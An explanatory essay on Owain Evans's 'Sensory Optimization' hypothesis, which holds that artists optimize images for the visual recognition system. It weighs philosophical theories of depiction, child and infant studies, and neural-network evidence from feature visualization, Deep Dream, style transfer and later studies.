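# Owain Evans's "Sensory Optimization": neural networks as a model of how people make and understand art

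## Two views of how people understand stylized pictures

In November 2019 Owain Evans, a researcher then at the University of Oxford, published *Sensory Optimization*, a paper on the cognitive science of visual art. He argued that artists make pictures by adjusting physical objects until those objects have the right effect on the human object-recognition system. His main evidence was that people had generated images that look like art using artificial neural networks trained only to label objects in photographs. He announced the paper on the forum LessWrong on 9 November, under the title *Neural nets as a model for how humans make and understand visual art*, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 16 November.

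The paper opens with six artworks, including the bulls on a Sumerian lyre from about 2500 BC, the horses in a Chinese tomb fresco and a seated woman by Picasso. None of them could be mistaken for a photograph, yet viewers recognize the animals at once, even if they have never studied Sumerian art. Photographs are less puzzling because they send the eye roughly the same pattern of light as the scene would have. Since stylized pictures don't do this, there must be another explanation for how people recognize what they depict.

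Evans divided the possible explanations into two positions. The Art-specific position is that understanding stylized pictures takes abilities specific to art, whether people inherit them or learn them from their culture. The Generalist position is that the abilities people already use for everything else (recognizing objects, using their hands, thinking) are enough for both understanding and making such pictures. Everyone agrees that artists use some of each, but they disagree about which abilities are required.

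### The Art-specific position

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the most thorough defence of the learned version of this position in *Languages of Art* (1968). He first argued that a picture of a bull does not represent a bull because it looks like one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) explains his argument, a duke resembles his portrait as much as the portrait resembles him, but the duke does not represent the portrait. A painting also resembles a copy of itself far more closely than it resembles any duke, yet it does not represent the copy. And any two things resemble each other in some respect. Goodman concluded that viewers notice the resemblances that their system of representation has made relevant.

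For Goodman, a picture is a kind of label that stands for its subject as a name does. Pictures differ from words in how many features of the mark affect its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) gives his example of a Hokusai drawing made of the same line as an electrocardiogram. Only the relative distances along the line matter in the electrocardiogram, but in the drawing the thickness, colour and contrast matter too, and any small change may alter what the drawing depicts. Goodman held that the link between marks and things is conventional for both words and pictures, including realistic ones. In his view there is "no innocent eye", and a realistic style is simply a familiar one. He pointed out that a picture in reverse perspective carries as much information as one in ordinary perspective, and looks wrong only to people who grew up with the ordinary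 kind.

The best-known objection to Goodman's view comes from the philosophers Flint Schier and Richard Wollheim. Someone who can recognize a picture of a cat, and who knows what dogs look like, can recognize a picture of a dog, whereas knowing the French word *chat* doesn't help anyone understand *chien*. If pictures were a code, people should have to learn the picture for each new animal separately. Defenders of Goodman can reply that some conventional systems, such as guitar tablature, also let people read new symbols without being taught each one. A second objection seems to me harder to answer. Goodman never stated a rule that correlates a pictorial mark with its object. Evans wanted to explain why certain marks came to stand for dogs, but Goodman left that question to anthropologists and historians.

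These objections don't rule out a milder version of the view. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vaniver suggested that people read stick figures easily because they have exchanged them all their lives. Evans granted that this history probably contributes, but noted that readers quickly master abstract styles they have never seen before, such as in a new comic.

Denis Dutton, a philosopher who taught in New Zealand and wrote *The Art Instinct* (2009), argued for the inherited version. In *Art and Human Reality* (2009), he named three signs that evolution shaped the arts directly. People take intense pleasure in the arts, they enjoy the arts of distant cultures, as Brazilians enjoy Japanese prints, and small children show artistic behaviour without being taught. For example, a three-year-old at a pretend tea party knows which of three empty cups has "spilled" and needs refilling. Dutton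 also did fieldwork in a carving village on the Sepik River in New Guinea, where he found that the carvers and expert European curators picked out the same works as the best. Matthen, in *Critical Notice of Dutton*, reports that Dutton thought the arts evolved mainly through mate choice, because skill in art advertised a good mind and good minds attracted partners.

Evans grouped Goodman and Dutton together, but they disagree about nearly everything else. If Goodman is right, someone who hasn't learned a system of depiction should be unable to understand its pictures. Dutton thought this absurd. He cited the old story of an African villager who could not see a person in a photograph, and called the lesson people drew from it "loopy social constructionist ideology".

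That remark also shows why Dutton's work is weak support for the Art-specific position. Pleasure, universality and early onset concern why people want and value art, and they are little evidence of whether recognizing a painted bull takes any special machinery. Someone could accept an evolved drive to make art and still think that ordinary vision is enough to recognize what it depicts. Dutton's impatience with the photograph story suggests that he would not have objected to this view. Ellen Dissanayake (2014), whose books on art and evolution Dutton counted among his earliest influences, made a related criticism in *Denis Dutton*. She judged that his book fails to show that art was adaptive, and that it deals more with aesthetic response than with making art.

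### The Generalist position

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that art is close to universal but denies that it is an adaptation. In *Art Because We Can*, he tests whether a trait is an adaptation by working out from engineering alone what a device for some purpose would need, and only then checking whether the organism has it. Depth perception passes because geometry shows that two eyes can measure distance by comparing their images, and human vision does this. The claim that art bonds the group fails because no independent analysis predicts that painting would bond anyone. Pinker considers Dutton's mate-choice theory a proper hypothesis, but one that fits the facts badly. Most artists are more like a pensioner painting sunsets than like Picasso, and people do not visit museums to find mates among the artists. He therefore classes art as a by-product, like the redness of blood, which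 is a side effect of the chemistry of carrying oxygen. Matthen objects that natural selection should be the default assumption for any universal trait. That argument remains open, but the Generalist position on pictures needs only the narrower claim that seeing what they depict takes no art-specific skill.

To explain how general vision could cope with a picture that looks so unlike its subject, Evans borrowed a comparison from the art historian Ernst Gombrich. Gombrich's *Art and Illusion* (1960) likens artists to locksmiths who forge "master keys for opening the mysterious locks of our senses", locks that only nature could open before. Like a burglar at a safe, the artist cannot see the mechanism and has to probe until something gives way. A picture can work without closely resembling its subject, just as a skeleton key need not look like the original key so long as it moves the same pins.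 Goodman held that the viewer needs a key to read a painting, whereas Gombrich treats the painting itself as a key to the viewer's senses.

Gombrich was not a pure generalist. Goodman took the attack on the innocent eye partly from him, and Gombrich had titled the lectures behind his book "The Visible World and the Language of Art".

In *The Science of Art* (1999), the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein proposed that people understand stylized pictures through a mechanism like peak shift, an effect in animal learning. A rat rewarded for choosing a rectangle with sides in the ratio 3:2 over a square will respond even more strongly to a 4:1 rectangle it has never seen. It has learned a rule, roughly "the longer the better", rather than memorized a shape. Ramachandran and Hirstein suggest that a cartoonist drawing Richard Nixon does something similar by finding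 how his face differs from the average face and enlarging the difference, so that the drawing looks more like Nixon than his own face does. If *a* is the average face and *n* is Nixon's, the caricature is *a* + *k*(*n* − *a*), with *k* greater than 1.

Their second example comes from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen. A gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's beak, which has a red spot near the tip. The chick pecks just as hard at a brown stick with a red dot, and even harder at a long thin stick with three red stripes, which hardly looks like a beak to a human. The striped stick is a superstimulus, an artificial input that triggers a response more strongly than the natural inputs the response developed for. Ramachandran and Hirstein write that if gulls had an art gallery, the striped stick would hang in it as a Picasso.

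Pinker has applied similar reasoning to abstract art. In a passage of *How the Mind Works* quoted in *From the Outset* (2000), he asks why people enjoy zigzags, polka dots and spirals, and notes that vision researchers had proposed these same motifs as the features the visual system picks out to find surfaces and objects. According to *The Independent*, people's delight in art is perhaps the product of "a useless technology for pressing our pleasure buttons".

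None of this is direct evidence about people looking at paintings. A chick's harder pecking doesn't show that it finds the stick beautiful, and Ramachandran and Hirstein admit that nobody knows which basic forms the human visual system uses. Evans conceded that neuroscience could not yet explain why exciting low-level visual features should give pleasure. But the animal work is useful for the question of recognition, since it shows that a stimulus can differ greatly from a natural object and that this difference can strengthen the response the object normally produces.

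### Evidence from people without pictures

The two positions lead to different predictions about a person who has never seen a picture. Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, came close to testing this on a single boy. (Evans describes the experimenters as two professors studying their own son, but the paper refers only to "the parents".) The boy learned his words from toys and other solid objects. His parents kept pictures away from him as far as they could, and nobody ever named one where he could hear.

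They could not keep every picture away from him. A Japanese print hung in a room he often passed through, and billboards lined the roads. Six times he came across a picture book or glimpsed the label on a jar of baby food. A spinning top had elves on it, and his high chair had a transfer of some babies. By 19 months he was looking for pictures. The arrangement ended after he caught sight of a horse on a television in the next room and shouted "dog", and twisted round in the high chair, pointed at the transfer and said "baby".

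The boy then received 21 pictures on small cards, one at a time, of objects including a car, a shoe, a doll and a key. With one exception, he saw every line drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so that he could not carry a name over from the photograph to the drawing. Two judges who had not been present first listened to recordings of him naming the real objects, to get used to his pronunciation. Then, using only the test recordings, they identified each picture he had been looking at by choosing from eight possible names. Counting only the line drawings that both judges identified correctly, Hochberg and Brooks put the probability of such a match by chance well below 0.01. After a month with picture books, during which nobody named a picture for him, the boy took a second test with new pictures.

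The result is messier than Evans's summary, in which the child "immediately recognized" what the drawings showed. The study tested only one boy, who chattered throughout, and the judges may have sometimes heard "shoe" when he was saying "thank you" for a card. In the second test he promptly called one drawing of a wire cube a box but was unsure about another, a difference one would not expect from an adult.

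The child had glimpsed some pictures by accident, and Hochberg and Brooks accepted that a child who had seen none might have done worse, though they doubted it. Their argument rests on the lack of instruction, because in Goodman's kind of system someone has to teach which marks stand for which things, and nobody had taught this child. Hochberg and Brooks inferred that people have an unlearned tendency to respond to lines on paper as they have learned to respond to the edges of real surfaces. I find this persuasive against the idea that pictures are an assigned code, at least for simple drawings of familiar things. It isn't evidence against Dutton's view, because a boy without picture books still has whatever instincts human evolution gave him.

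Studies of infants support the same view. Evans cites work in which babies recognized objects in pictures before they were six months old, too early for anyone to have explained pictures to them. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (2014), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, describes nine-month-olds who learned about an object from a picture and applied what they had learned to the object itself. But most babies see plenty of pictures, so these findings are better evidence that understanding pictures doesn't require verbal teaching than that it doesn't require exposure.

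Evidence from adults who grew up without pictures supports the Generalist position less well. Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, drew on experiments in Africa and concluded that perceiving pictures requires some form of learning. Part of the conflict may come from treating two abilities as one. Hochberg and Brooks noted that the one relevant African study they knew of, by W. Hudson, tested where people located things in a picture's space, not whether they could tell what the things were. A viewer could recognize a drawn antelope and still need practice to judge how far away it is. Evans called this literature "equivocal" and said he knew of no systematic evidence against his view. He predicted that adults who grew up without pictures should understand them "with minimal instruction", so quite a few results that show initial difficulty would still be consistent with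 his view.

### A deprivation experiment for networks

Nobody is likely to raise a large group of children without pictures. Hochberg and Brooks themselves warned that such research "should not be undertaken lightly". Evans proposed depriving a neural network instead.

Evans had convolutional neural networks in mind. Such a network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The early layers slide small filters across the grid and measure how well each patch matches each filter. Later layers combine those measurements into responses to larger patterns, such as a snout. The last layer assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list. During training, a program feeds in labelled photographs and adjusts the network's internal numbers bit by bit so that the correct label gets a higher probability. Evans used the term "recognition net" for a convolutional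 network trained this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

By 2019, networks of this general kind approached human accuracy on many sets of images, which made the comparison with people worth attempting. The boy's success did not rule out Dutton's explanation, but a network has no ancestors from whom it could inherit an art instinct. The experimenter also controls everything the network has seen, and so can rule out an art education. If a recognition network can still cope with stylized pictures, then general object recognition can be enough without either. Whether people manage it the same way is a further question, and Evans needed separate arguments to address it.

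The network's deprivation is imperfect too, because ImageNet contains a little art, for example in its photos of jigsaw puzzles and books. Evans replied that the network never has to identify what that art depicts, since the correct label is "jigsaw puzzle" whatever scene is on the puzzle. The boy was in much the same position when driving past the billboards. But the network is a weaker test case than the boy in another respect. His parents kept photographs from him as well as drawings, whereas a recognition network is trained only on photographs, which people took and processed for other people to look at.

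When Evans wrote, no one had run the network experiment systematically. He based his argument on two existing techniques, feature visualization and style transfer, which use what a recognition net has learned from photos to produce new images.

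## Evans's case that artists optimize for the visual system

### Feature visualization

Training a recognition net changes its internal numbers, called weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. The goal is an image that maximizes the activation of some chosen part of the network, for example the output for the label "fox". Evans writes this as

x* = argmax fᵢ(x)

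Here x is the list of pixel values, fᵢ(x) is the probability that the network assigns to label i, and "argmax" picks the x that maximizes this probability. According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), Erhan, Bengio and others introduced this problem under the name "activation maximization".

There are too many possible images to try them all, so the program starts from random noise or a photo and improves it in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which brightening each pixel would raise the activation. It then changes all the pixels at once, each in proportion to its rate.

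To illustrate one such step, suppose an image has two pixels with brightness x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.5, and a neuron's activation is 3x₁ − x₂, which is 0.1. The gradient is (3, −1), because brightening the first pixel raises the activation three times as fast as brightening the second lowers it. A step of 0.1 along the gradient adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second, so the new image is (0.5, 0.4) and its activation is 1.1. A training step would have changed the weights, 3 and −1, and left the pixels alone. In a real network the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recompute it at every step.

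In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimized images for single neurons and whole channels as well as for labels. A channel consists of one filter's responses at every position in the image. For labels, they got better-looking pictures by maximizing the network's raw score than by maximizing the probability. They suspected that the easiest way to make "fox" more probable is often to make every other label less probable, which does little to put a fox in the picture.

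Without constraints, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the network strongly but looks like nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalizing sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting and rotating the image slightly before each step so that only patterns that survive the movement build up. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Evans's *Neural nets as a model for how humans make and understand visual art* (2019), suspected that this tuning amounts to training the system to make art, since researchers kept adjusting the settings until the pictures looked good. Evans replied that the adjustment is very simple and quite unlike training on art. He is right about where the content comes from, because a rule that neighbouring pixels should be similar contains no information about foxes. But people chose the settings by eye, so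 some of the images' appeal may come from the researchers' taste.

Later work also suggests that a simple constraint can be enough. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) built each image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and optimized all the layers together. Using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, they obtained coherent pictures of volcanoes and of Cambridge on a winter night without training an image generator. The result shows that a model can learn a lot about how pictures look without practising making them. It doesn't test the Generalist position, because CLIP learned from images from the web, which include plenty of art.

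Evans's own best examples came from a robust network, one trained on deliberately altered images so that small pixel changes do not easily change its answer. The images that maximize its outputs for "dog", "bird" and "insect" look like dogs, birds and insects. This is surprising because the network only had to tell the animals apart, and a network could separate zebras from horses by checking for stripes, without any information about the shape of either. The images can also show what the training photos had in common. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images of dumbbells, and each dumbbell had a muscular arm attached, probably because every training photo of a dumbbell included someone lifting it.

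Neurons in the middle of a network tend to produce parts of objects, such as pointed dog snouts or the tops of screws. Those in earlier layers produce grids, spots, webs and zigzags. Evans notes that these forms are common in abstract and decorative art, which fits Pinker's explanation of why people enjoy them. The resemblance is suggestive but weak evidence, because grids and zigzags are among the simplest patterns to draw, and people could draw them for any reason.

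### Deep Dream and its dogs

Deep Dream is a version of feature visualization that Mordvintsev and his colleagues at Google published in June 2015. It maximizes the sum of the squared activations of an entire layer, rather than the activation of one neuron or label. Because the activations are squared, increasing a strong one adds more to the total than increasing a weak one by the same amount. Raising an activation from 3 to 3.1 adds 0.61, while raising one from 1 to 1.1 adds only 0.21. The program therefore amplifies patterns that the network already detects faintly in the picture. Mordvintsev and his colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like one, which strengthens the bird response on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears.

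Deep Dream usually produces dogs when it is run on a recognition net. The standard training set for these nets comes from the ImageNet competition, and 120 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organizers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds in 2012 to test fine distinctions. In *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann (2020) notes that separating a miniature schnauzer from a dalmatian is a very different problem from separating a lobster from a teakettle. A network that has to tell breeds apart needs many detectors for snouts, ears and fur, and Deep Dream amplifies all of them at once. A network trained on Places, a collection of photos of scenes, fills its images with arches and windows instead.

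One of Evans's examples is a photo of meatballs that Deep Dream turned into dog heads. From a distance the two versions look almost the same, but up close the altered one is full of eyes, scales and insect legs. Evans compares this to caricature, which also evokes a lot with little visual information. Deep Dream also produces hybrids, such as a "Pig-Snail" and a "Camel-Bird", and Evans notes that hybrid creatures are common in human art too.

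Evans describes these pictures as art for the recognition net rather than for people. He is interested in the fact that people also find them intense, even though nobody optimized them for human eyes. Their reaction matters more to his argument than the dogs in the pictures, which are an accident of how a competition chose its categories.

### Style transfer

Human artists also do things that feature visualization doesn't. They reuse the styles of earlier works, and they translate a moving, full-colour, three-dimensional view into a medium like ink on paper. Evans found a simple version of both in style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, introduced. It takes a content image c and a style image s, and searches for a new image with the content of one and the style of the other:

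x* = argmin [α L_c(x, c) + β L_s(x, s)]

The content loss L_c measures how much the new image's content differs from that of c, and the style loss L_s measures how much its style differs from that of s. The weights α and β set how much each loss counts, and "argmin" selects the image with the smallest weighted total.

Content here means the activations in one of the network's later layers. These activations record which objects are present and roughly how they are arranged, but they don't determine the exact pixels. Style consists of correlations between channels. For each pair of channels in a layer, the program multiplies their activations at every position and adds up the products. The style loss measures how much these sums differ between the new image and the style image, across several layers.

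Because the products are summed over positions, style records which features occur together but not where they occur. Suppose a layer has two channels, one responding to stripes and one to blue, and only two positions, left and right. The stripe channel has activations (2, 1) and the blue channel has (3, 0). The stripe channel multiplied by itself gives 4 + 1 = 5, the blue channel by itself gives 9 + 0 = 9, and the two together give 6 + 0 = 6. Now swap left and right, and the activations become (1, 2) and (0, 3). The sums are still 5, 9 and 6, so the style is unchanged, although the content has changed. If only the blue moves, the joint sum drops from 6 to 3, because the blue no longer coincides with the strong stripes.

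The process is otherwise the same as before, with gradients taken over pixels and the weights fixed. Gatys and colleagues started from white noise and combined a photo of the riverfront in Tübingen with paintings by Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. The houses stay where they were in the photo, while the colours and local textures come from the painting. When β is very large compared with α, the result is a texture with hardly any houses. Including the later layers in the style loss gives smoother images, because their filters cover larger patches and so preserve larger structures.

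Evans concluded from results like these that features learned from photos are general enough to capture the low-level structure of paintings, and that the network can recognize a dog even when the dog has crayon textures unlike anything in the network's training data. The second conclusion could be circular, because the program adjusted the image until the network's activations matched those for a dog. Evans answers that people see the dog too, so the match isn't a quirk of the network. That is reasonable, but the check was informal. The results also concern style only in a narrow sense, since, as Evans acknowledges, colours, textures and brush strokes are only part of what an art historian means by the word.

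Evans makes the stronger claim that a network that can create such images must also understand them. The direct test is to give a network finished paintings, and the results were mixed. Evans cites an experiment in which YOLO, a recognition system trained without art, did fairly well on European paintings but much worse than humans. When he tried a later version on a Picasso, it labelled the people "stop sign" and "frisbee". A network can evidently be used to make some stylized pictures and still fail to recognize what is in others that people understand at a glance.

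To recognize an object, a neural network has to ignore changes in appearance that don't change what the object is, and a representation that separates content from appearance would help it do this. In 2015, Gatys and his colleagues conjectured that people's ability to make and enjoy art might likewise come mainly from the visual system's powers of inference. Evans's paper develops this conjecture and adds the superstimulus idea from feature visualization.

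### Woodcuts and ink prints

Evans proposed an extension of style transfer, which he called Medium Transfer. It replaces the style loss, which only influences the result, with the limits of a physical medium, which can't be traded off against other goals. In his example, the program would choose where to cut a block of wood so that the recognition net's activations for the finished print are close to those for the original photo. Every candidate would be a possible woodcut, and therefore monochrome and coarse in detail. The program couldn't use grey or fine shading to restore the lost information, so it would have to match the activations through its choice of cuts.

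The artist Tom White had already built something close to this. His *Perception Engines* series consists of abstract ink drawings that recognition networks label as everyday objects. *Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019) describes a drawing system that varies the placement, thickness and colour of a few strokes. The system keeps changes that raise the score for a chosen label, in effect averaged over a group of networks. White then made physical prints and photographed them.

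 The recognition nets classified the prints in the same way as the digital originals.

White's print of a tick is the most thoroughly tested example. He used six networks to guide the drawing, and a photo of the print scored very highly for "tick" on all six and on seven others he had not used. One of those seven responded more strongly to the print than to any of the 50 photos of real ticks in ImageNet's validation set, so the print is literally a superstimulus. White made another drawing using networks he had trained on his own collection of photos of eyes. Google's commercial image service, whose training data he did not know, labelled it "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash".

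To find out whether people see the same things, White showed four pairs of drawings to 12 students who didn't know the research. All of them matched every pair to the right label. But they chose from only four words (chicken, tripod, cabbage and starfish), and picking out the starfish from four drawings is much easier than naming it unprompted. Hertzmann (2019), in *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art*, calls White's images "barely-recognizable abstractions" of real objects. The survey shows that the drawings carry some information that people and networks share, but it doesn't show that people would recognize them as readily as they recognize the bulls on the Sumerian lyre.

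### The Sensory Optimization Hypothesis

Evans introduced the term "Sensory Optimization" for processes that combine feature visualization with style transfer. He gave them three defining properties:

1. Local optimization creates the image, and its target is a certain pattern of activation in a visual recognition system.
2. The image activates features of that system more strongly than the training images do (the superstimulus property).
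3. The image is in a different physical medium and style from the training images (the transcription property).

The definition of Sensory Optimization doesn't mention gradients or artificial networks, so a person could in principle perform it. The Sensory Optimization Hypothesis has two premises. The first is that any system that has human-level visual recognition and can perform Sensory Optimization can also understand and create basic visual art (roughly, stylized, expressive representations in a physical medium). The second is that humans can perform Sensory Optimization.

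If both premises are true, visual art needed neither a visual language nor an evolved art instinct, and probably emerged once people were intelligent enough to carry out the search. Artists could borrow a style from earlier work without any art-specific ability, although in practice most have a lot of training. Children and adults who are new to pictures should need little instruction. Evans made no firm prediction about other primates. Some spontaneously recognize objects in black-and-white photos but make little art, perhaps because they lack the intelligence for the search.

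The network images are partial evidence for the first premise. They show that object recognition learned from photos contains enough information to guide the making of some art-like pictures. They don't show a system making art on its own, because a programmer chose the objective and ran the optimization, and people selected which results to show. Evans had no experiment for the second premise. He offered a conjecture about how people might optimize images this way, supported by some familiar facts about human judgment.

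### How a person could do it

Painters can't observe the activation of neurons in their own visual cortex, and Evans thought it unclear whether people are aware of activation levels even subconsciously. He proposed two judgments that could substitute for activation levels. People can judge how typical something is of its kind, such as whether someone looks like a typical boxer or has typical ears. They can also judge how diagnostic a feature is, meaning how well it distinguishes one kind of thing from others, as stripes distinguish a tiger. An artist could deliberately aim for either quality. For the style transfer half of the process, Evans noted that people without expertise can tell how well two paintings match in style when they see them side by side.

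Typicality and diagnosticity are plausible stand-ins, but they can favor different images. A drawing of the most typical face stays close to the average, whereas a caricature moves away from it. Diagnosticity fits the superstimulus idea well, and typicality fits it less well. Evans cited work that associates beauty with typicality and the vividness of caricature with diagnosticity, which suggests that artists might pursue one or the other depending on their purpose. Nobody had shown that either judgment tracks activation in the brain.

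The artist must then improve the picture without a gradient. In the two-pixel example, someone who couldn't see the formula could brighten the first pixel by 0.1 and see the activation rise from 0.1 to 0.4. They could then undo that change, brighten the second pixel and see the activation fall to zero. Those two trials are enough to tell which way to change each pixel. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take that many trials for a single step. A painter also works one stroke at a time and needs many eye movements to take in a large canvas. Evans calls searching without a gradient "blackbox search", and Gombrich's burglar has to search the same way.

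Steiner objected on LessWrong that Deep Dream is therefore not a model of what people do when they make art. He argued that the human process differs in overall structure as well as in detail, and draws on much more of human psychology. Evans replied that he had never claimed human creation resembles gradient descent, and that his model captures only some properties of art. In his account, people make up for the lack of gradients with general intelligence. They develop a feel for promising moves, as chess players do, and plan a composition before its details. They also invent techniques such as linear perspective and learn from one another. He thinks people developed metal tools, architecture and cooking through the same kind of intelligent trial and error.

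White's drawing system gives this reply some support, because it used random search instead of gradients and still found drawings that the networks recognized. This shows that gradients are unnecessary, but not that a person could finish the search in a reasonable time, since the system had exact scores and could keep trying without tiring. The reply also weakens the model, because if general intelligence does most of the searching, the network experiments are little guide to how artists actually work. What remains is mainly the claim that artists look for effects on the visual system. Artists can easily check for those effects by looking at their own work. As Evans pointed out, a painter who hides a face in a rock knows that the illusion will work on others because it works on the painter.

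Evans suggested that a succession of artists can carry out Sensory Optimization together, each starting from the best results so far. Medieval painters of the Madonna, for example, made only small changes to the content and style of earlier Madonnas. This allows far more exploration than one artist could manage in a lifetime. It works only if the artists and their viewers have similar visual systems, since otherwise an improvement for one would not be one for the next. Evans added that the remaining differences between people's visual systems might partly explain why their tastes in art differ.

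## Does making art require having seen art?

Evans's networks learned from photographs, which differ from what people ordinarily see. Evans raised this objection himself and called the photos in ImageNet "one step on the road towards art". The photos are still and rectangular, and a network trained on them may learn some of the photographers' habits, which would make it less surprising that its images resemble art. Evans proposed training a network on raw binocular video instead, shot with a shaky camera from varied points of view, but he did not run the experiment.

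In the LessWrong discussion, Vaniver thought it unsurprising that image-generating networks handle perspective well. Evans answered that these networks learn from a huge number of photos, each of which is already a perfect projection of a three-dimensional scene onto a flat grid. People invented perspective without photos to copy, though they had mirrors and some primitive projection techniques. Evans thus concedes that at least one apparently artistic skill may come from the format of the training data.

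Two other objections from that discussion concern exposure. Vaniver suggested that people learn stick figures by exchanging them, and proposed taking a network that can both classify and generate images and testing what further training it needs. Evans pointed to work at DeepMind in which a program developed abstract styles of depiction without human drawings to imitate. Charlie Steiner, who called the tuning of Deep Dream "grad student descent", remembered the first pictures, from 2015, as less pretty than the later ones. Evans thought the first ones were already very impressive. If he is right, later tuning can't explain most of the effect.

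### Style transfer without training

Evans took style transfer as evidence that training on photos teaches a network to capture the low-level structure of paintings and to recognize a dog in unfamiliar textures. Experiments published three years before his paper weaken both conclusions.

He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, took the network that Gatys and his colleagues had used and replaced its learned weights with random numbers. The new network couldn't recognize objects, but style transfer still worked. They rendered a photo of a university in the styles of van Gogh, Munch, Picasso, Matisse and Monet, and the results looked about as good as the trained network's, though the trained network produced slightly smoother lines. For each layer, they drew several random sets of weights and kept the one that best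 reconstructed a picture of a monkey, which is very little training compared with the 1.3 million labelled photos used to train the original network.

Gatys had reported that random weights produced only noise, but he later co-wrote a paper that contradicted this finding, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016). The researchers used a network with a single layer of 1,024 random filters, in eight sizes from 3 to 55 pixels across. This network often matched the trained 19-layer network at reproducing textures and sometimes beat it, although its samples varied less. The researchers suspected that the earlier attempt had failed because the optimization stopped too soon.

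Random filters can do this because each one responds differently to different patches of an image. A thousand filters give about half a million pairwise correlations, and an image that matches nearly all of them can't differ much in texture from the original. Hertzmann (2018), in *Image Stylization*, concluded that the architecture, or perhaps the number of correlations, mattered more than the training data.

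The conclusion about recognizing the dog is just as weak. In the random network, every convolutional layer kept enough information to rebuild the original photo almost exactly, so a program that matches those activations will preserve the dog's outline whether or not the network recognizes dogs. The later layers of a trained network discard much more of the photo. Matching them may therefore involve something closer to object recognition, but a good-looking result doesn't prove that it does.

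Feature visualization doesn't have this problem, because a random network has no output that stands for "fox". Evans's case is therefore stronger if it rests on the robust network's animals and White's ink drawings rather than on style transfer.

### Recognizing drawings after seeing only photographs

The most direct test of the Generalist position is to show drawings to a network that has seen only photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues came close to running this test on a large scale in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They sorted about 200 million captioned images from the web into natural images and "renditions", meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. They trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million natural images and compared them with models trained on an equally large random sample of the whole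 collection, of which roughly 8 to 14% were renditions.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The network trained without renditions was slightly better than the random-sample network at natural images but less than half as good at drawings and paintings. The gap stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs of the same kind would probably not close it. Mayilvahanan and his colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because, as earlier studies found, networks rely heavily on texture, which line drawings mostly leave out.

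This result counts against Evans's model but doesn't refute it. A score of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of labels to choose from, so some ability carries over from photos. Networks that had seen more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. That resembles Evans's prediction that adults new to pictures would need only a little instruction.

Evans could also reply that his hypothesis applies only to systems with human-level recognition, and a network that gets 40% on natural images is not one. But if human-level recognition includes recognizing drawings, then a system that has it understands drawings by definition. Testing the hypothesis requires a standard of recognition that leaves pictures out, such as performance on real objects, and a network that meets the standard before it sees a drawing.

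People do much better. According to *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment*, they recognize line drawings of scenes almost as efficiently as photographs. But most adults have seen drawings all their lives, so the fair comparison is with Hochberg and Brooks's boy, who had hardly seen any. His test was much easier than the network's, though. For now, the evidence that general vision is enough comes more from that one child than from networks.

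The study also found that at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, about 5,000 pictures, are renditions, so Evans's "deprivation" was imperfect.

### Learning a style from a few paintings

Evans's question covers making drawings as well as understanding them. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained on almost no art could learn to make images in an artist's style from a few examples. They used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step, guided by a caption.

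The researchers built the training set from a large collection of photos, removing any whose caption contained words such as "painting" or "sculpture", then any that CLIP scored as similar to art terms. This left 9.11 million photo-caption pairs. One researcher looked through 10,000 of them and found about 70 that contained some art (0.7%), compared with 315 in a sample from the original collection. None of the 70 was a painting, and most were sculptures, logos or installations. At that rate, the full set would still contain roughly 65,000 images with some art. The model's captions were processed by a text-only language model because CLIP was trained on images that included art and might have passed on what it had learned.

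Ren and her colleagues then chose 17 artists and collected 9 to 50 paintings by each. For each artist, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on those paintings. Each painting's caption ended with a made-up word for the artist's style. A second term in the training objective penalized the model for changing its output when the caption lacked that word. Without this term, the model learned the style much less well, and its score on an automatic measure of style fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

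In the user study, 42 people saw three works by an artist and chose which of two generated images better matched the style. They preferred the adapted model's image 76.2% of the time over one from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on some 600 million images but received only the artist's name as a guide to the style. This comparison favored the adapted model, which was adapted using about 20 paintings. When Stable Diffusion also had an adapter, the two models were about equal at restyling existing images.

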